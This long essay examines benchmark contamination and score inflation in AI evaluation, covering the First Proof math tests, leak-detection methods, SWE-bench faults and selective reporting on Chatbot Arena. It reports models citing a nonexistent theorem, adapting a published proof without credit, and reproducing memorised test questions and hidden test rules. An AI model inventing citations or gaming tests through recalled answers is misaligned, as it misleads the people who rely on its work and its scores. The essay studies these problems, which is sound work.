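On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI also disclosed some of the information that Tao wanted. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions amount to roughly 6% of them, and a typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. But it published the prompts for only ten proofs. One of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the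 standard procedure, so the three-hour figure is a poor guide to how much computing it took.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. When the solver also supplies the formal statement, as OpenAI did, readers have to check that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues thought the zeta result left little room for rigging, because its statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. In Epoch's benchmark, the statements were public before the models started, so a solver could not adjust them to fit a proof.

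The October papers also solved many of Bloom's chosen problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, up from five at the start of September. The proofs are now public, so future models may train on them. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so their results are not affected.

For later models, Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before their training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This prevents models from scoring by recalling published proofs, but not proofs a company has kept private. It also leaves a smaller and probably harder test. Astra's official score on the 51 problems that remained at the end of October would be zero, because both problems it solved would be excluded. The solved problems can still help identify a weak model. If a later model can't prove a conjecture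 that Astra proved for $247, it is probably worse at mathematics than Astra, especially if the proof was in its training data.

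## First Proof, ten new problems at a time

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The organisers use each batch of ten problems once and then release it with their solutions, so nobody can train on the answers before the test. Epoch's Erdős benchmark also avoids leaked answers, but does so by using problems that nobody has solved. First Proof's problems all have proofs of a few pages, so current systems can solve a fair number of them.

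Three batches appeared in 2026, in February, June and October. The first was an open experiment with hardly any rules, and the other two were controlled tests.

### The February experiment

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer, posted the first ten questions on 5 February. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and released the readable versions about a week later. Encryption hid the answers from developers and stopped the mathematicians from changing a proof after seeing what the AI systems had produced.

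First Proof says that its list "should not be considered a benchmark in its current form", because ten questions are too few and there is no marking scheme. The same statement can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt. The list is also hard to lengthen, because a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

The authors tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct. Both questions were close to published work. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, found the model's method more efficient than her own, then found its main idea in an existing paper. On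 question 1, ChatGPT cited a note on Hairer's website as a detailed proof, but the note contained only a short sketch. The authors had screened about 20 candidate questions with AI systems, partly to catch earlier answers, but such screening clearly misses some related work.

OpenAI entered an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five of its ten attempts (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as very likely correct. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation, so it would be unfair to call it rigging. But the result doesn't show how many questions the model would have solved by itself.

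Amateurs also took part. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records about 48 hours of conversation between a man called Joe, two copies of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which checked their work. Howlett found that several other submissions seemed to come from similar week-long dialogues, with mathematicians checking the results.

Marking the proofs was also difficult. When the official answers came out, OpenAI's chief scientist thought that six of the company's attempts were probably right. Within a week, OpenAI had accepted that one of them, on question 2, was wrong. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set question 8, could see that one AI proof must have a gap because it ignored an obvious compatibility problem, but he had to read it carefully to find the faulty step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an attempt at question 7 by Aletheia, Google's mathematics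 system, that contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first. GPT-5.4 struggled to refute the error precisely, so using another model to mark the proofs would have been risky.

According to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts in February vastly outperformed their public models. Better models, staff time and repeated attempts may each explain part of the gap, but nobody measured the human help.

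### Rules for the second batch

The organisers designed the June batch as a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that block most of the ways a company could have rigged the February round.

Trying a problem on a commercial model before the test can leak it if the company keeps the prompt. In February the authors had switched off data sharing, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept prompts for three days and OpenAI for 30. Google could also keep chats for up to three years if its reviewers had read them. In April the organisers allowed trials only under zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store a prompt after answering it. This excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms. The organisers still had to trust the companies to keep their word. The problems reached the companies'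 servers during the real test, but this mattered little because First Proof published them within two weeks.

A contributor who also worked for an AI company could leak a problem, or choose one that suited the company's model. Contributors therefore promised not to take jobs or consulting work with AI companies from March to September 2026. The promise does not cover a job that starts in October, but the June problems were no longer secret by then.

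To prevent hidden human help and selective reporting, First Proof ran every test itself on rented computers. Each system received all ten problems, had 24 hours and got no further instructions. It could use only models available to the public by 28 May, and its makers had to let First Proof publish their code. A company therefore couldn't enter a secret model or submit the best of many attempts. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that the public-access rule kept out Google's Aletheia. The June results therefore show what a mathematician could buy, and companies may have had much better systems.

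Abouzaid and colleagues rate the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". Some doubt remains because a commercial model runs on its owner's servers, where outsiders cannot see which version answers a request. A company could in principle recognise the organisers' account and give it a better version than customers get. This would be risky, because customers can run the same test with the published prompts and problems and compare the results.

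The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide the systems' identities from the referees, who might mark a proof more generously or more harshly if they knew which company's model had written it. About 30 specialists marked the solutions at a two-day meeting at Harvard, with two or three to each solution. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

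First Proof also published the systems' logs, their costs and the referee reports. Complete logs make it harder to conceal human help or discard a bad run. They can also reveal unintended differences in treatment. In June, errors in OpenAI's interface left one system, ProofCouncil, with no answer to problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem passed, but it came from a separate retry.

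### Who solved what

Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal marking by mathematicians. Four systems produced 39 solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes five systems in the October round, which had similar rules but allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. The table counts passes under each round's own rules.

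| Round | System | Main model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, without a harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
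| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

The four June systems together solved seven of the ten problems, though no single system solved more than six. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, about a random process with an abrupt push at zero, impressed the referees most. The problem had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different argument that also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

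No system passed problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees also complained that the systems often proved the routine parts in tedious detail and hurried through the difficult ones.

Momus may have been at a disadvantage because it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of several models on which the organisers had tried the problems in the April trials. None of those models had solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which had not been in the trials. Phan and colleagues' filter for Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect on GPT-4o's first score. Timeouts also corrupted part of Momus's run, so its single pass is a poor measure of either the harness or the model.

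Harnesses were expensive to run. UCLA's system cost $4,799 and passed five problems, and ProofCouncil cost $3,186. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems as UCLA's system without a harness, for $117.

### A new problem with an old proof

Problem 2 shows how closely an unpublished problem can follow published work. A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. If the strip is too short for its width, the paper has to stretch or tear. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, settling a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface of flat triangles that can stretch in some directions and shrink in others, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

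Three of the four systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ChatGPT cited his paper, but only as background for a different part of the argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line, reusing his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even the labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. UCLA's system also reused the labels. It cited two other authors on the subject but not Schwartz, an omission that one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that anyone would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a human had submitted it.

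Schwartz had expected something like this. In a statement he registered before the test, he wrote that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate it. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could translate it fairly quickly, but that the problem might take years without the paper. The systems' success is therefore good evidence that they can find and adapt a relevant proof, which is useful to a working mathematician, but poor evidence that they could have invented one.

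Nobody had leaked the answer or trained a model on it, so this was not rigging, or even contamination in the usual sense. Adamczewski and Bloom treat overlap with earlier work as a spectrum, from copying a known solution to recombining known techniques. Using a test only once protects it against copying but does little about recombination, and a model with broad knowledge of the literature has an advantage on any problem that resembles an old one.

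Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suspected that the three problems nobody solved in June were further from published work, not necessarily harder. Problem 4 fits this explanation, since Guth's method came from a paper he had never published. Problems 10 and 7 fit it less well. Problem 10 was a translation of a published argument about groups into another field, and no system passed it. Problem 7 was about a mathematical object that its authors had only just defined, and all four systems passed. Its authors had solved the problem themselves in an afternoon, after spending two or three hours trying to prove the wrong answer.

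### Negative marks in October

For the third batch, the organisers wanted to discourage systems from submitting proofs they had little reason to trust, because a referee may need hours to find what is wrong with one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave separate scores for exposition and for crediting earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, explains that a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness, and a system passed a problem if its correctness scores averaged at least 0.5.

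Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a blank 0. A system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it submits a proof. This is above zero only if p is above one half, so a system that wants a high total should leave the question blank when it is probably wrong. Without the penalty, it should always submit something.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Siege left five problems blank. It passed three of the five it attempted. But most people quote the number of passes, to which a blank and a bad proof both add nothing. A company that cares mainly about that number still has no reason to hold back a doubtful answer. The penalty would work better if the headline result were the average score.

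First Proof (2026) reported that each October problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil passed nine problems at a cost of $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra passed seven for $36. The organisers worried that access to computing power could become a barrier in basic research. But an expensive harness does not guarantee a better result. MerLean, which used Astra as one of its two models, passed three fewer problems than Astra did without a harness.

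The systems credited other people's work better than in June, though not well. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

With ten problems, small gaps in the table mean little. If ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did plus two more, both differences would favour the same system half the time even if the two were equally good. The open-weight result is much firmer. Astra passed seven problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize passed none that Astra failed. If these two systems were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same system only one time in 64.

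First Proof concluded that open-weight systems were much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch had measured across general benchmarks. Referees found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model in December 2025, which would put the lag at ten months or more. But the test included only one open-weight system, and First Proof did not run Kimi K3 without its harness. Given MerLean's result, the harness may have caused some of the failure.

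### Money from the companies under test

The February round had no funding. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* welcomed it as a rare chance for the press to cover mathematics and AI without industry sponsorship. By June, First Proof had asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test, and had received money from Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of the October round included Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the American defence research agency DARPA, and two charitable funds.

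The companies' donations are unrestricted, so the donors can't tie the money to a particular use, but First Proof sets its own limits. It spends the donations on creating problems and assessing solutions, which includes modest research funding for each referee, and does not use them to pay its editors or directors. In its press release for October, it limits the Anthropic and OpenAI money to scientific and outreach activities. First Proof is a registered non-profit foundation and publishes its expenses. It used separate grants from other foundations to test the academic teams' systems.

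These terms are much better than the ones Epoch accepted from OpenAI for FrontierMath. First Proof doesn't show donors the problems early, and it names its donors when it publishes the results. OpenAI donated, but its model still passed fewer problems than ProofCouncil in June.

The rules can't remove the organisers' interest in future donations, and a donor embarrassed by a batch could stop giving. Anonymous marking protects individual verdicts from this pressure, but the editors still choose the problems, decide which systems may enter and write the press release. Nothing suggests that they have favoured anyone. Readers can check many of their decisions in the published record, but not what a donor might have said to them in private.

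### The price of using each problem once

Using each set of problems only once requires a constant supply of expert work. In June, each of the 39 solutions had at least two referee reports, for a total of at least 78 in one round of ten problems. Referees had also checked the human solutions beforehand, and the contributors had to keep finished results unpublished for months. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but the systems tested in First Proof write ordinary mathematical prose, and part of the project's purpose is to find out whether mathematicians can use it.

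It is also hard to make two batches equally difficult, because the organisers cannot reliably predict which problems AI systems will fail to solve. They asked contributors how hard their problems were, but the June estimates were a poor guide to what the systems would find difficult. Problem 6 had taken its authors four or five months, but two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. The contributors of problem 10 estimated that a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks, but no system passed.

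This weakens comparisons over time. First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. It apparently counted problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to the technical fault, as solved in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* similarly gave the best June score as "six or seven". Even if two batches were equally difficult, a system with a constant 60% success rate would solve at least two more problems in the second batch about one time in four. The October problems also allowed longer proofs, and the referees used a new marking scale. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds for similar reasons. OpenAI's models very probably improved between June and October, but First Proof's two scores are only modest evidence of that.

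A conventional benchmark could settle this by giving the old problems to the new model, but First Proof can do so only with problems whose solutions are already public. Others have started doing this anyway. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own harness solved all ten June problems, counting one partial pass, and nine of the October ones. Its makers turned off web search so that the system could not look up the answers. But on the October problems, they lifted the time limit for the two it had not solved, and a language model marked the answers by comparing their conclusions with the published ones. This is a much weaker check than First Proof's, because a faulty proof can still reach the required conclusion, as ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 did by using a theorem that did not exist.

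Once solutions are public, later models can learn them, so a used batch has the same weaknesses as any other public list. Companies may still quote scores on it, and readers would have to notice that the score came from an old batch and not from First Proof's own test. The organisers plan a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027, with open-weight systems tested separately. Models released between the October test and that batch have no new First Proof problems to solve in the meantime.

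## How leaks are detected and how well the defences work

Seven cases can't show how common leaks are. People examined these tests closely because they were famous or because somebody was already suspicious. For broader evidence, researchers have looked for leaked questions in many models and benchmarks at once. All their methods miss some leaks, and some also raise false alarms.

### Searching text for test questions

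A developer can search its own training text for runs of words from the test, as OpenAI did with the Winograd schemas. The search misses paraphrases and translations.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that used a looser measure, similarity to the training data. On two programming benchmarks, they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to that data. Leaks may not explain all of that gap, since a problem that resembles a lot of public code is probably common and fairly easy.

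Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they search the web for the test questions instead. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, has GPT-5 look through Google results for each question. When GPT-5 flagged a question as leaked, human checkers agreed 86% of the time, but it missed many of the leaks they found. Even if a question is on the web, it may not be in a particular model's training data.

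### Asking a model to complete the test

Other methods need only the model. A tester can type the first half of a question and see whether the model continues it word for word, or hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A model that had never seen the question could work out the right answer, but not the exact wording of a wrong one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspiciously high accuracy.

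These tests can give false positives and false negatives. A model that has never seen a question may still guess its second half from clues in the first, or guess a wrong option because it is obvious. A model trained on paraphrases may answer correctly but be unable to reproduce the exact wording.

Testers can also use the probability a model gives each word, if its operator reveals it. A method called Min-K% Prob uses only the words in a question to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Most unfamiliar text contains a few words that are hard to predict. If the model gives even those a fairly high probability, it may have trained on the text, though the words in plain, predictable writing also get fairly high probabilities.

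*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods on 335 cases, and they were correct in 201 (60%). None of the methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. This is a serious weakness because training on a benchmark's practice questions is usually allowed, but training on its test questions is not. The developers of Soofi S confused the two kinds of question when they trained on rephrased GPQA questions.

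*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) attributes such failures to two problems. The tester compares the suspect questions with questions that can't have been in the model's training data, but the two sets may differ in subject or style, and the detector then picks up that difference. The sample may also be too small to show anything. A list of twenty famous questions would almost always be too small. The paper also cites research showing that developers can evade detection with little effort, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test.

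### Whole test questions in base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 study of four public base models, provides the strongest recent evidence of leaks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another question as leaked only if no part of it was in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with its options and the official answer.

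ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often did this. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, it wrote out 15 more, and 14 of them matched the test exactly, in the same order. On HumanEval, a programming test, it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from an original problem. The order and the misspelling suggest that the model had trained on a copy of the test, not just on web pages that quoted a few questions.

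| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) questions leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

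ERNIE reproduced about 155 of the 448 GPQA questions despite the creators' precautions, which is discouraging for people who design tests. Either Baidu did not filter out files with the canary string, or the questions reached its training data in copies without it.

The strict matching rule misses many leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions, and ERNIE's leak rate on it was only 6.1%. ERNIE had presumably seen the problems, but it did not reproduce those solutions. The rule also flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, the large set of pronoun puzzles, as leaked for each of the four models. Many of those puzzles come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write the second after reading the first. The researchers do not treat those matches as evidence of a leak.

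The recomputed averages also need care because they count every leaked question as one the model could not have solved by itself, which is too harsh. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, but a modern model could certainly solve more of those short problems. If the search found all the leaks, ERNIE's fair average lies between 68.55 and 85.17. The other three models' averages lie inside that range, so ERNIE could rank anywhere from first to last among the four.

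A careless crawl or a mislabelled file could have had the same result, so this evidence does not show that Baidu meant to cheat. Four models are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But developers can avoid it, since DeepSeek and Tencent, which made Hy3, released strong models with few detectable leaks.

The same study looked for leaks in fine-tuned models. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no ranges for the voices. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. This evidence is weaker than a question reproduced word for word, because vocal ranges are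 in any harmony textbook and another model decided what counted as a hidden rule.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model that has memorised test questions should do better on problems published before the end of its training data than on later ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, collects problems by date so that testers can make this comparison. A lower score on the later problems could also mean they are harder. A tester can check this with a second model whose training data ends six months later. If the second model's score drops six months later than the first's, harder problems are unlikely to be the reason. The method depends on developers accurately reporting when their training data ends, including data used in fine-tuning.

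Testing models on sibling questions, which are new questions written in the style of an existing set, doesn't depend on dates. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, GSM1k. GSM8K had become a standard test of school arithmetic, and its questions and answers were on the web. The researchers had people write about a thousand new problems in the same style. They checked that the two sets were similar in the share of problems people could solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

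Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. With about a thousand questions in each set and scores near 80%, the margin of error on such a drop is about 3.5 points, so chance can't easily explain the largest ones. The new questions probably weren't harder, because harder questions should have lowered the leading models' scores too. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, which is what memorisation would produce.

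GSM1k remains a good example of how to build sibling questions, but it is expensive to copy, and school arithmetic no longer challenges the leading models. It could still be useful for testing a suspect model such as ERNIE, which scored 91% on GSM8K after apparently training on most of it. Running ERNIE on GSM1k would show how much of that score came from recall.

An easier method is to alter existing tasks, as Castillo did when he varied the animal and the vehicle in Willison's pelican test. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may suggest leakage, but some of the altered tasks may also be harder. Unlike the GSM1k comparison, this one does not include a model that did equally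 well on both versions.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks for a fix, which hidden tests check. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon quoted the score in most major announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting it.

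OpenAI checked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the bug report. Other tests checked for features that were not in the task description. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

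GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1. A programmer who had read Django's release notes would have had the same advantage without cheating. For tasks taken from public software, it is hard to distinguish leaked answers from ordinary knowledge of the field.

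To look for clearer cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the official fixes and could adapt its questions after each reply. Another model checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash described one fix down to the line numbers when the question contained only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

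This is good evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. It is weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated, because OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests were too lax. The other 24.7% mostly had misleading prompts or unstated requirements. A model that failed all of this second group could score no more than 75.3%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them.

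### Publishing the best of many scores

A company can also inflate its results without any leaked questions. Chatbot Arena has no answer key to leak, because it ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the rating of only the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. To show how this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck. A company that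 could publish only the higher rating would still have gained those places.

The benefit grows with the number of attempts. If each rating has a standard error of about 10 points, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary box in their paper still gives 100 points for 10. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that its own analysis found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed.

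Both figures can be right under different conditions. Arena's figure is about what 50 identical models with a standard error of 5 points would produce. The simulation assumes that the versions differ in quality, so some of its 50-point gain comes from choosing a model that voters on the site do prefer. That part of the gain is real, although the model may not be better at other things.

Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the luck, but they don't reveal the scores of the unreleased versions, which was Willison's objection to Arena's first reply. Some of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they have an interest in the dispute too.

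Frequent testing also gives companies more of the site's questions to learn from. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues made Arena conversations 70% of a model's fine-tuning data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result still shows that training on one kind of question can raise a model's score on similar questions.

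### Does rewriting leaked questions help?

The obvious way to repair a leaked public test is to reword it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, using ten models and five benchmarks. They chose models that showed no sign of having been trained on the questions, then trained copies of them on the tests. The mild version included the questions once, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, while the intensive version made three passes through the test questions alone.

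Sun and colleagues compared results question by question, because total scores can hide a change in what the test measures. For example, a model that gets the first two of five questions right before rewriting and the last two right afterwards scores 40% both times. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model that has not trained on the originals gets the same result before and after rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals. A perfect rewriting method would score 1 on both.

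The table gives some of the results for MMLU.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild training | Resistance, intensive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Heavy rewording, with added context and more options in a new order | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis of the same subject | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

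Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference, as mild training on the test changed the result on about 12% of the original questions and about 11% of those with synonyms. New questions removed most of the effect, but they no longer tested the same thing. In one case, a request for the products of a simple chemical reaction became a comparison of several reactions. Heavy rewording could also make the official answer wrong. For example, it added the United States to a question about the voting age, and the original answer no longer applied.

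*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* concludes that no method improved resistance on all five benchmarks. Translation into Chinese worked very well on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, scoring above 0.96 on both measures, but it did not help on GSM8K.

These results weaken a common check on famous questions, which is to reword them and see whether the model still answers well. A model that has learned the original question may also do better on a lightly reworded copy, so GPT-4's good answers to reworded versions of two of Marcus's questions are weaker evidence against memorisation than they seemed. A new question that needs the same knowledge is a better check, provided that somebody confirms it is equally hard.

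The study's models were fairly small, and larger ones may respond differently. The researchers also used three detection methods to decide which models were clean, and such methods are often wrong. RepliQA avoids that problem because it was new and its facts were fictional.

### Secret tests and how long they last

Keeping questions secret is the other common defence. In their main study, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and judged 29 to be highly saturated, based on the scores of the top five models. Secret benchmarks were as saturated as public ones, which might suggest that secrecy doesn't work. The researchers advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone for a long-lasting test.

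The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were secret. If secret and public tests saturated at the same overall rate of 48%, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four secret ones saturated. So even if none had, the result would not have met the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating margins of error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so MATH-500 counted as having about 22 questions instead of 500. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on it, and its saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 questions, the same formula gives about 0.14, which is "low" on the study's scale. The adjustment changes the order of the benchmarks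 much less than their labels, so comparisons between types of benchmark are more reliable than the count of 29.

Saturation does not measure cheating, because the leading models may all have become good at the task. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated even though OpenAI had never seen some of the solutions.

Cheating can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If four models score 80% honestly and a fifth scores 95% because it was trained on the answers, the top models are easy to tell apart. The study can therefore help designers judge how long a secret test may stay useful, but it can't show whether secrecy prevents leaks. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how often models reproduce secret and public questions, or how much their scores fall on similar questions written to match each set.

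Larger tests also tended to be less saturated, as did expert-written tests compared with others of similar age. First Proof has expert authors, but each batch has only ten problems.

### Rankings and audit trails

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studied training on the test task, believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has also studied why they led to progress despite their faults.

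One likely reason is that researchers mainly needed comparisons. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying the photographs in a benchmark called ImageNet, which persuaded many people to work on neural networks. The exact score mattered much less than the lead. A benchmark that inflates every model's score by about the same amount can still rank the models correctly. Similarly, the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam lowered all the scores without changing the order much.

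Leaked questions can change a ranking if they raise some models' scores more than others'. Suppose one model would score 70% without leaks and another 65%. If leaks add ten points to both scores, the first model stays ahead, but if they add ten points only to the second, it wins by five. The effect was uneven across the four base models, with ERNIE's average depending on leaked questions far more than DeepSeek's did.

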